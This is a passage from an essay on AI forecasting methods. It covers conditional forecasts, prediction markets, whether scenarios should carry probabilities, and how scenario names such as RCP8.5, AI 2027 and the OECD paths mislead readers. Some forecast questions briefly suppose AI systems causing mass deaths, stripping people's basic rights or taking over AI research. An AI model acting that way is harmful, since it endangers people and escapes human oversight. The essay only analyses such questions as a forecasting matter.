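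Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities used to rank the questions. The top question, which removed 6.3 percent of the uncertainty, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The second, which removed 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would take away basic rights from many people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best of these removed only 0.28 percent. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

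Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, most of whom were already much more worried about AI, put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. Scenarios chosen by one group might therefore leave out the condition that would change the other group's mind.

The evidence from McCaslin and colleagues is thin because eight people made most of the forecasts and spent no more than a minute on each. Learning the answer to even the best question would remove about 6 percent of the uncertainty. They also didn't require a condition to cause the outcome. Mass deaths from AI, for example, would be an important warning sign, but a government couldn't infer from that how much preventing one such disaster would reduce the risk of extinction.

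### When the condition never happens

Researchers score an ordinary forecast by comparing it with the outcome, but they can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. If the panel votes for "moderate" in 2030, researchers cannot score the forecast of 3.3 percent growth after rapid progress. They can score at most one of each respondent's three conditional forecasts, and the forecasts they are least likely to be able to score are those about unlikely extremes, which matter most for stress tests.

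A prize for accuracy that researchers pay only if the condition occurs still encourages honest answers, because respondents' answers don't affect their payment if it doesn't occur. But the prize gives them little reason to work hard, since a $100 prize that depends on a condition with a 14 percent chance is worth $14 on average. Karger and colleagues paid by the hour instead and gave prizes for the best written explanations.

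A good score would not confirm the effect of the condition. If progress is rapid and growth reaches 3.3 percent, we still won't know what growth would have been without rapid progress.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking about many conditions that will soon be settled. If someone answers fifty conditional questions, each with a 20 percent chance that its condition occurs, about ten will be scored, and those scores give some indication of how far to trust the other answers. This works better for everyday conditions than for unprecedented ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill for use when answers are years away, including accuracy on other questions and comparisons with fellow forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments.

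Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters by how well they predict other forecasters' answers, so it gives a result immediately, even for a condition that never occurs. But it can reward a shared mistake. Someone who had perfectly predicted the low forecasts that Todd found among superforecasters would have earned an excellent score while making the same error.

### Betting on conditions

A conditional prediction market pays people for accurate forecasts. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if, say, AI reaches a milestone by 2030. If the stated condition doesn't occur, the market cancels all trades and refunds the money. The price should settle near the probability of the milestone given the condition. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system called futarchy, in which governments adopt a policy if such markets predict better results with it than without it.

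Critics reply that the prices can reflect correlation when the government needs to know the effect. Suppose traders are considering a pause in AI development, and think governments are more likely to impose one if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. The numbers are invented:

| | Alarming progress (40% likely) | Ordinary progress (60% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone with a pause | 60% | 15% |
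| Chance of the milestone without a pause | 80% | 30% |

A pause makes the milestone less likely whether or not progress is alarming. But most pauses happen when progress is alarming, so the "pause" contract trades at 51 cents and the "no pause" contract at 41. A government that read the prices as effects would conclude that a pause raises the chance of the milestone by 10 points, when imposing one would lower it from 50 to 33 percent. Better-informed traders would not remove this error, because 51 and 41 cents are the correct prices given what the contracts pay.

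Hanson answers that the distortion arises only if decision-makers know something the traders don't. If officials can trade too, and the market stays open until just before the decision, the prices will already reflect whether progress is alarming. Depending on whether it is, they would be 60 and 80 cents or 15 and 30, and either pair would show the effect correctly. This argument is convincing for a company choosing between two products on a fixed date. But a decision about a pause might come at any time and rest on classified information, and officials who traded on that information would be accused of corruption.

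Another remedy is to write the shared cause into the contract. One pair of markets would cover a pause after a specified jump in capabilities, and another pair would cover a pause without one. This splits traders among more markets and works only if someone has identified the cause.

Random decisions would fix the problem completely. If a government drew lots in 5 percent of cases and the market refunded trades in all the others, those random decisions would carry no hidden information, and the prices would be 33 and 50 cents. Traders would lose 95 percent of their potential winnings to refunds unless the market raised payments to compensate. It's hard to imagine a government drawing lots over whether to halt AI development, though it might do so for smaller decisions, such as which companies to inspect.

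Researchers can ask people directly what effect a policy would have. Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate what each of six policies would do by itself, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought that a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by one percentage point by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. If the US adopts the programme nationwide, nobody will see what participation would have been without it, so this forecast can't be scored in the usual way. If a government introduced retraining in randomly chosen regions first, researchers could compare those regions with the others.

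## Should each scenario carry a probability?

The surveys in the previous section asked people how likely each level of AI progress was. Organisations that publish AI scenarios often refuse to estimate this. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2030 scenarios, and there are none in the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues or in a set written for the OECD. Critics think scenarios without probabilities leave out what planners most need to know.

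### The OECD's four paths to 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built the OECD's scenarios from past trends, published research and interviews with nine experts. Each scenario has a rule for how the time horizon on software tasks grows from 137 minutes.

| Scenario | Rule | Software horizon in mid-2030 | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
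|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Does tasks of a few hours, with detailed prompting and checking | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Does well-defined tasks of hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every 7 months | 24 days | Does many month-long digital projects under general direction | Moore's law |
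| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

These days are 24 hours long, so "24 days" means 576 hours of human work, or about three and a half of METR's working months. Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Robotic intelligence, for example, stays at 2 in the two slower scenarios and reaches 3 and 4 in the others. Eight variations change the mix of abilities. In one, "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory falls behind, which also holds back social skills and problem solving.

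Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and decline to assign likelihoods. But they report that the experts' expectations matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, so readers can still infer a ranking. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on these scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, and they also call a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible.

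The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the plateau in the Progress Stalls scenario that same month, with a time horizon that METR estimates at 12 hours. Even the lower end of METR's interval was above the plateau. Under the rule for Progress Continues, the horizon would not have reached 12 hours until early 2027, or the second half of 2026 if we raise the starting point to match METR's newer tasks. AI progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the scenario describes.

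### The climate scientists' quarrel

Climate researchers had a similar argument in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios for 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions and refused to call any more likely than the others. A footnote in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls them all "equally sound".

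In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people had to assess how likely warming was before they could combat it. The IPCC's projections for 2100 ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 °C, and without probabilities a policymaker couldn't tell whether the top of that range was a remote possibility or as likely as not.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but that nobody can rerun a century of economic and political history.

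In the same month, two climate scientists published a probability distribution for future warming. The IPCC had not given likelihoods for its emissions scenarios, so the scientists treated 35 of them as equally likely. In effect, they used the number of scenarios of each kind as evidence of how likely that kind was. If the IPCC's modellers had written a few more scenarios with heavy coal use, high warming would have looked more probable.

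In a later article, *The worst-case scenario*, Schneider gave a more ordinary reason for the missing probabilities. The authors couldn't agree on which scenario was most probable. Their disagreement is a reason to publish several people's probabilities side by side, but it doesn't show that such probabilities are meaningless.

### The case against probabilities

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. All three problems seem to apply to AI. For example, two reasonable models gave opposite answers about whether AI researchers could keep progress accelerating without much more compute. An expert who gives Progress Accelerates a 17 percent chance has to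 choose between such models with little evidence, and the precise number hides how weak the basis for that choice is. Lempert and colleagues add that policymakers tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their values, so publishing numbers may not resolve their disagreements.

Waiting for data doesn't always help either. In Korinek and colleagues' economic scenarios, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. They point out that AI's small effect on jobs so far could mean that its impact will stay modest, or that a much more extreme change has just begun.

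Even a forecaster with good evidence would struggle to assign a useful probability to a narrative scenario. Every added detail lowers the chance that the whole narrative is right, so a long narrative and its rivals each have a probability close to zero.

The British scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to because they overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of each and perhaps to move from one to another. If progress slowed until 2028 and then took off, several scenarios would be partly right, and no one could say which probability to score. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for "Take-Off" would be the chance of a take-off if the British government took no action, and many readers would miss that condition.

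Finally, busy readers may ignore scenarios with low probabilities. The economists in the previous section gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and a ministry could easily plan only for slower progress. Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around comfortable futures that seem probable. They argue that preparing for harder cases often produces measures that also work in easier ones.

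### The case for probabilities

Planners who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a programme that would prevent $20 billion of losses if AI progress is rapid, and would achieve nothing otherwise. If the programme costs C, prevents losses of L, and p is the chance of rapid progress, it pays for itself on average when

p > C / L

Here the threshold is 10 percent. A minister who judges by average costs and rejects the programme is acting as if the chance of rapid progress were below 10 percent. The minister may care about more than the average, and might pay extra to avoid a disaster, but it still matters whether the chance is 1 percent or 30 percent, because no government can afford to prepare fully for every plausible scenario.

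Probabilities also show when scenarios have gone out of date. If Hobbs and colleagues had given Progress Stalls a 20 percent chance in October 2025, they would have had an obvious reason to lower it in February. Without probabilities, the scenario still appears as plausible as the others.

M. Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the IPCC's approach in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). They argued that detailed storylines make some futures easy to imagine, so those futures seem likelier and the others get less attention. Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent this, because readers form an impression of likelihood from the story itself. But Morgan and Keith agreed that a single path has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so they wanted probabilities assigned to ranges of outcomes.

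### What scenarios do to people's judgment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of added detail on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the second and 0.14 percent for the first. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

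Writers of AI scenarios routinely add causes in this way. "AI progress slows because a blockade of Taiwan cuts off chips" may feel more likely than "AI progress slows", even though a blockade is only one of many possible causes of a slowdown. We can't infer from the experiment how much this inflates AI forecasts, because it concerned very unlikely events and different people answered the two questions. In other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many cases out of 100 fitted each description, so this wording is worth trying.

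Paul Schoemaker saw a benefit in the same tendency. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he reported experiments in which MBA students gave confidence ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with several scenarios. The ranges generally widened. He thought the students' bias toward believing stories had offset their overconfidence by making neglected outcomes feel more likely. Working with several scenarios could therefore help an official who has only one AI date in mind. It would do little for someone like Lifland, whose 80 percent range for an automated coder already ran from 2027 to 2070.

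Philip Tetlock's results, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), are less encouraging. Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of several possible futures for countries such as Canada, had them work through detailed scenarios, and asked again. Exactly one of the futures had to occur, so the probabilities should have summed to one. After the exercise they summed to well over one, because people raised the probability of each future they imagined without lowering the others enough. Experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this error than those who relied on one big theory.

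Rescaling probabilities to sum to 100 percent doesn't necessarily remove the bias that vivid stories introduce. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, then reads vivid stories about the last two and changes the numbers to 60, 45 and 35. These sum to 140, and rescaling them gives 43, 32 and 25 percent. The forecaster now rates rapid progress two and a half times as likely as before, despite learning nothing new about AI. It's therefore better to collect probabilities before people read the stories, and to ask again afterwards only if the stories contain evidence.

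In the field experiments in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked working freight transport planners to judge infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. Using multiple scenarios didn't make the planners less confident on average, which casts doubt on how far Schoemaker's result applies outside the classroom. But they favoured an investment more after seeing a scenario in which it did well, and less after seeing one in which it did badly. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer flexible options. Whoever selects the scenarios can therefore influence the decision without stating any probability.

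None of these experiments concerned AI, and they mostly tested how imagining a story affects people, whereas the dispute is about whether giving the story a probability helps. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of officials the same AI scenarios, with probabilities for only one group, and seeing whether the group without probabilities prepares for a wider range of outcomes or just spends its money less well.

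### Probabilities for assumptions and ranges

The objection that a number would be meaningless is strongest for whole stories, while planners mostly need probabilities for a few specific events. One compromise is to give a probability only for the changed assumption. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and the scenario arrives in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent relatively arbitrary and show that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 percent, in 2034 with 3 percent, and in 2037 with no shortening at all. A forecaster could estimate the chance that doublings will shorten by at least 10 percent each time without judging the scenario's claims about robots and social skills. The forecaster shouldn't later present that estimate as the chance of the whole scenario.

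Another option is to divide one measurable outcome into ranges that cover every case without overlap. The "best matching" wording in the expert panel's survey has a similar effect for descriptions. The table divides METR's 50% horizon this way, starting from the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded by May 2026, with boundaries at one working month and one calendar month.

| Longest horizon reached by mid-2030 | Nearest OECD scenario | Average doubling time from May 2026 |
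|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Progress Stalls | No further growth |
| Over 16 and up to 167 hours | Progress Slows | More than 15 months |
| Over 167 and up to 730 hours | Progress Continues | 9 to 15 months |
| Over 730 hours | Progress Accelerates | Less than 9 months |

A forecaster can now assign probabilities that sum to 100 percent, and anyone with an agreed measurement can score them in 2030. However, the last range is too wide and needs to be split, perhaps at one and ten working years. Even the slowest of METR's three trends, a doubling about every 6.5 months, leads to that range, and most forecasters would put nearly all of their probability there. Hobbs and colleagues stopped at a month because they think the measure breaks down for longer tasks, so the new ranges may need a different measure.

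Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the decision. Analysts run a model thousands of times, separate the runs where a policy works from those where it fails, and look for what the failures have in common. They then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different policy. In the example of the $2 billion programme, that threshold was 10 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a probability of 12.6 percent, economists 14.0 and the public 18.1, so all three groups would approve the programme without having to agree on the probability. If the programme cost $3 billion, the threshold would be 15 percent and only the public would approve, so more work on the probability would be worthwhile.

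This method still requires judgment, because analysts choose the model, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. Lempert and colleagues accept that forecasting first is probably more useful when science can define the problem well or when there are few ways to hedge. Planners can also decide in advance what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that scenarios with long timelines would need revising if AI could complete multiweek software projects on its own, or if it had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

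### Variants that need no probability

A variant that changes one input can be useful without a probability, because its result is a difference between two runs. In the earlier example, slowing the doubling time from 131 to 200 days delayed the one-month horizon by 8.6 months. That figure applies whether a reader gives the slowdown a 10 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. If the baseline is the only alternative, the expected delay is 0.9 months at 10 percent and 4.3 months at 50 percent. When new evidence arrives, readers can change their probabilities and keep the 8.6-month figure. A bundled story is harder to reuse, because a reader who rejects one of its details can't tell how much of the result to keep.

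Policy variants need probabilities even less. Legislators considering a 60-day waiting period want to know what it would do, and they decide whether it happens. But a company deciding how to prepare for the law needs to know how likely it is to pass, so whether a variant needs a probability may depend on the reader.

An analyst who gives no probabilities should still explain why each assumption is possible and how they chose the variants. Otherwise readers may count the variants, as the two climate scientists did with the emissions scenarios, and conclude from five slow ones and one fast one that AI progress will probably be slow.

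## How should a scenario be named?

Readers also judge a scenario's likelihood partly by its name. Journalists and officials usually repeat the name and leave out the table of assumptions, so many people never learn anything else about the scenario. A name can be an assumption label, which describes what the analyst put into the model, such as "compute growth halves from 2028", or an outcome label, which describes the model's output, such as "one-month tasks in 2033".

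### What changed, to what and from when

The safest label gives the assumption that the analyst changed, its new value and the date of the change. "Doubling time of 200 days from January 2027" would suit one of the stress tests above, which put a one-year time horizon in August 2029. If METR corrects its measurements or the analyst finds a bug, the August 2029 date will move but the label will still be true. A label based on the result, such as "One-year tasks in 2029", might need replacing after every revision.

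Whitfill and colleagues named their scenarios fairly well when they projected time horizons for two paths of computing power. They called the path without a slowdown "Compute Trend Continues". This path reaches a one-month horizon in 2029 on their baseline and in mid-2027 on the trend since 2023, but the name fits either way because it describes only the compute path. They called the slower path "OpenAI Compute Projection + Extrapolation", so readers can see where the numbers come from and that some are extrapolated.

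Both names could be more exact. The "trend" is the growth from 2018 to 2025 in OpenAI's compute for training and experiments, excluding compute for serving customers. The second name omits the slowdown in growth from about 2028. The two paths also start from slightly different levels, because one begins on the fitted trend line and the other at the last data point. Whitfill and colleagues explain in a footnote that this doesn't affect their forecast, which depends only on growth rates. That kind of detail belongs in a note, since a name that included everything would be too long.

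Labels that suggest a likelihood have a different problem, which is ambiguity. "Base case" can mean the reference run or the most likely one. "Conservative" is worse, because to an investor it means assuming slow AI progress, while to a safety regulator it means assuming fast progress.

An analyst can check a label by imagining that someone else puts the same inputs into a different model. If the label could then be false, it describes an outcome.

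### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-documented case of a misleading scenario name comes from climate research. Around 2010, climate researchers agreed on four standard paths for greenhouse gases, the Representative Concentration Pathways, and numbered them by the extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, reaches about 8.5 watts per square metre. The energy modellers who built it assumed no climate policy, a population of 12 billion by 2100 and slow improvement in energy technology.

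Many researchers and journalists came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The phrase fits one of the scenario's assumptions, the lack of climate policy, but readers naturally took it to mean where the world was heading. The IPCC's 2014 assessment projected that emissions without new climate policy would be between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, so the nickname led readers to treat the top of the range as if it were the middle.

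In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". They wrote that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought policies at the time pointed to about 3 °C of warming. A study that compared a new policy with RCP8.5 would therefore credit the policy with avoiding emissions that probably wouldn't have happened even without the policy.

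Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions* (2020). They considered RCP8.5 the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies, and total emissions since 2005 were within 1 percent of the scenario's. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already below the scenario's.

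Part of this dispute was about dates, because a path can match emissions up to 2020, or even 2050, and still be a poor guide to 2100. If everyone had known the scenario as "no climate policy, 12 billion people and slow technical progress", they could have argued about whether each assumption still held.

Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 an "unlikely worst case". That label corrected the immediate misreading, but it still includes a judgement of likelihood, which will go out of date. "Worst" may also be wrong, since a scenario with the highest emissions doesn't necessarily have the poorest or most vulnerable population.

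### Newer names in climate and energy

The scenarios for the next round of climate modelling have plainer names, including High, Medium, Low and Very Low. In "High-to-Low", emissions stay high at first and then fall steeply. The names refer to emissions because many of the new runs start from emissions, and each climate model calculates the concentrations from them. The energy trapped in 2100 then differs between models, so a scenario can't be named after a single number like 8.5.

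These are good labels for a climate modeller, who takes emissions as given, but "High" has no fixed meaning. The designers judged that emissions in the old 8.5 scenario had become implausible, so the new High is lower. Anyone who compares "high-emissions" results from the two rounds will see less warming partly because the label now refers to lower emissions.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) names its main scenarios after policies. In 2019 it changed "New Policies Scenario" to "Stated Policies Scenario" to make clear that it included only plans governments had already announced. Critics had often treated the scenario as a forecast, for example by plotting its solar power figures against the much larger amounts companies later installed. The new name made the condition more obvious, although "stated" still needs a date because governments announce new plans every year.

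A scenario's name can describe one assumption correctly and still mislead if the analyst has changed another without mentioning it. In November 2025, the IEA brought back its Current Policies scenario after several years without it. Oil demand keeps growing to 2050 in that scenario but levels off around 2030 under Stated Policies. The two scenarios treat announced plans differently, but Current Policies also assumes that new energy technologies spread more slowly. A reader going by the names would attribute the whole difference in oil demand to announced plans.

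### The year in "AI 2027"

The title *AI 2027* contains a date, and readers treated the date as the authors' forecast. In a footnote to the original text, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors described the story as "something like our mode", with medians somewhat later. On November 22, 2025, they added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms top experts at practically all mental work.

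Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. They also thought that the progress shown during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which readers can't tell from the title.

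They had considered other names and held a survey to choose between them. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He later thought only the last would have been better than the name they chose. A reader objected that the story has very little about what superintelligence is like, so the title would have been misleading.

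The confusion became obvious in January 2026, after the authors' forecasts had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that some newspapers had implied the group was confident about 2027, and that several had compared its old most likely year with a new median. The table shows how much difference this makes. Like the group, it counts a forecast for a whole year as the middle of that year.

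| Forecaster | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Change in median | Apparent change from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

The mistaken comparison makes the change in Lifland's forecast look more than twice as large as it was. The most likely year had moved even less than the medians. In the interview, Lifland said that year was around 2028 or 2029 for both forecasters, one or two years after the date in the title.

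Other outlets treated the date as firmer than a forecast. In 2026 the Observer wrote of "one year to go until that prophesied AGI moment", while also reporting that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. eWeek's headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), suggested that the danger itself had moved further away. But the forecasts had changed partly because the group had built a new model, which doesn't delay the danger.

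By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters again thought that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. The title, which had looked wrong in January, therefore looked much better, although the story had not changed.

The title was only partly to blame. The group's website showed dates calculated with Lifland's settings and labeled them as his beside the chart, but four newspapers still attributed them to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group eventually made Kokotajlo's settings the default. An accurate label isn't enough when readers already expect something else, and the dates a website shows by default may matter more than how it labels them.

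Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 was part of why readers focused on timelines more than the authors had expected. The year has a different meaning in the title of the group's next major scenario, AI 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader who sees both titles could easily conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

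### "Progress Continues", "Slow Burn" and "Extreme"

The OECD's four scenario names, from "Progress Stalls" to "Progress Accelerates", describe a change relative to a trend without giving the trend. In "Progress Continues", the time horizon doubles every seven months. METR's newer data put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months, so if "Progress Continues" came true from now on, progress would have slowed sharply. The name "Doubling every seven months from 137 minutes" would still be accurate because it gives the rate and the starting point.

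Vague names also make it hard to notice when a scenario has failed. AI had passed the four-hour plateau in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario by February 2026, but the name still sounds plausible because progress could stall at a higher level. If the name had been "Plateau at four hours", readers would have known to discard the scenario.

AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", two of the British government's scenarios, but someone who knew only the names would probably expect slow progress in the first and advanced AI in the second. The name "Open Frontier" does at least refer to one of the scenario's assumptions, that anyone can download models close to the best. "Take-Off" describes the result but not its cause.

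Korinek and colleagues order their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios by how much AI transforms the economy by 2030, not by likelihood. But "extreme" can also mean improbable, and people disagree about how seriously to take that scenario. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the model considered it more of a thought experiment, but about 10 percent of the Americans in its survey reported expectations in line with it.

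News outlets interpreted the set of scenarios in several ways. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* put the extreme result in its headline, "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind", but left out the word "extreme", which would have warned readers that this was one of three cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, made clear that Anthropic wasn't saying which future was more likely. Nolan then used data on business adoption to argue that the slower path looked closer to the truth, which is a good way to use a scenario.

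Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* treats "extreme" as a measure of impact, as Korinek and colleagues intended, but calls the modest scenario the "most benign". It is the most benign for unemployment, but total labour income is higher in the substantial scenario. None of these three articles treats the name "extreme" as evidence that the scenario is unlikely, so the risk of that misreading may be smaller than it seems.

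Calling a scenario "extreme" can also suggest that nothing lies beyond it. Gizmodo complained that even the model's "most extreme edges" leave out human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the chance of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 percent. The model isn't meant to cover catastrophes, and a name that described its assumptions would not have implied that it did.

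A natural label for each scenario is the assumed share of tasks done with AI. In the model, this share is AI's reach multiplied by adoption, which gives 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. A second number could give the share of AI use that replaces workers, which is 50, 75 and 90 percent respectively.

Two numbers describe a scenario better than one word because Korinek and colleagues vary both how fast AI advances and how much it disrupts workers. In a footnote, they report a run with substantial progress and extreme disruption. GDP rises almost as much as in the substantial scenario but labour income falls, so the run has no obvious place on a scale from modest to extreme. It is easy to describe with two numbers, as "AI used for 12 percent of tasks, 90 percent of it replacing workers". Such names also show which combinations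 nobody has run, such as 30 percent of tasks with only half of that use replacing workers.

### Aren't vivid names easier to remember?

Short names are probably easier to remember than descriptive ones, and a scenario that nobody remembers is of little use. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Fewer people would probably have recommended it to their friends if it had been called "AI triples the speed of algorithmic research from January 2027".

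In 1991 and 1992, a group of politicians, business people, trade unionists and academics met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, to write four scenarios for South Africa's transition from apartheid. In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a genuine settlement. In "Lame Duck", the transition drags on under a weak government. In "Icarus", a new government spends more than the country can afford and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos", everyone rises slowly together. Adam Kahane, who led the discussions, reports that President F. W. de Klerk responded to the scenarios by insisting, "I am not an ostrich."

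These names worked because politicians could argue with them, but some of the conclusions were built into the names. Icarus falls into the sea in the myth, so an economist who thought that higher spending would pay for itself had to begin by disputing the name.

The opposite approach is to use codes. The IPCC's older emissions scenarios had names like A1B and B2, which favoured no particular outcome, but most readers had to look them up. People who can't remember a code will invent a nickname, which can be badly misleading, as "business as usual" was.

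A reasonable compromise is to use a short name in conversation and always print the assumption below it, including on charts that people are likely to copy. The short name should come from the assumption where possible. "Chip Blockade" is as vivid as "Slow Burn", and readers can tell from it what to imagine and what would make the scenario irrelevant.

### When a result makes a fair name

Whether a quantity is an assumption or an outcome depends on the model. Energy modellers calculated the concentrations in RCP8.5 from assumptions about population, technology and policy. Climate modellers took those concentrations as given and calculated temperatures, so the name RCP8.5 described their assumption quite well. Problems arose later, when readers of the climate studies no longer saw what the energy modellers had assumed.

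The same is true of "rapid progress". In a forecast of how quickly AI will advance, it's a poor name because it describes the outcome and leaves out the cause. Karger and colleagues could fairly use "rapid" to name a condition when they asked economists about growth, because they took the level of AI as given.

Adding the definition would still help. The survey described what AI could do at the end of 2030, and "rapid" describes how quickly it got there. People may disagree about what counts as rapid, particularly after a year of fast progress, but they can check whether AI does every freelance software job at least as well as any human. Researchers who borrow a result from another model should also state its condition. For example, an economist who takes a date from the AI Futures Project could write "AI takes over AI research in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown".

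### Do names change what people believe?

Experiments on scenario names seem to be rare, and none of those described here concerned AI. The closest evidence comes from research on titles and headlines. In *Altering Comprehension* (1977), Ely Kozminsky gave people the same passages under different titles, and they recalled more of the ideas that matched the title they had seen.

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested how misleading headlines affect readers. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent in the past year after falling by 10 percent over a decade. Some readers saw a headline about the small rise, and others saw one about the long decline. Misleading headlines made people worse at remembering the details of factual articles and at drawing correct inferences from opinion articles. The articles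 contained the right information, so a careful explanation below a misleading scenario name may not fully correct the impression it gives.

In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers in 24 countries interpret the IPCC's likelihood words. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 percent, but readers typically took it to mean considerably less. Readers came closer to the official meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words. This supports putting a number in a scenario label, though readers may respond differently to words for speed or impact than to words for probability.

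Researchers could easily test whether a scenario's name affects how likely people think it is. They could describe Anthropic's extreme scenario to two groups, call it "Extreme" for one and "AI used for 30 percent of tasks by 2030" for the other, and ask both how likely it is. Until someone does this, the case for naming scenarios after their assumptions rests mainly on examples such as RCP8.5 and on the fact that such names stay accurate when models change.

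### Five scenarios with new names

The names below are longer than the originals and would work best as subtitles. *AI 2027* is the hardest to rename because a story's writers choose both the causes and the results. Its new name refers to the speed-up of research, which causes most of the later events.

| Published name | Problem | Assumption label |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5, "business as usual" | The nickname sounds like the expected path | No climate policy, 12 billion people and slow technical progress to 2100 |
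| *AI 2027* | Readers take the most likely year for a median or a promise | AI triples the speed of algorithmic research from January 2027 |
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | No level or date | Time horizon doubles once from its 2025 level of 137 minutes, then stays flat |
| Slow Burn (UK) | No cause or date | Limits on compute, data and AI designs slow progress after 2028 |
| Extreme (Anthropic) | Describes the size of the result and can sound like a likelihood | AI used for 30 percent of tasks by 2030, 90 percent of it replacing workers |

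## What does a complete set look like, worked through with numbers?

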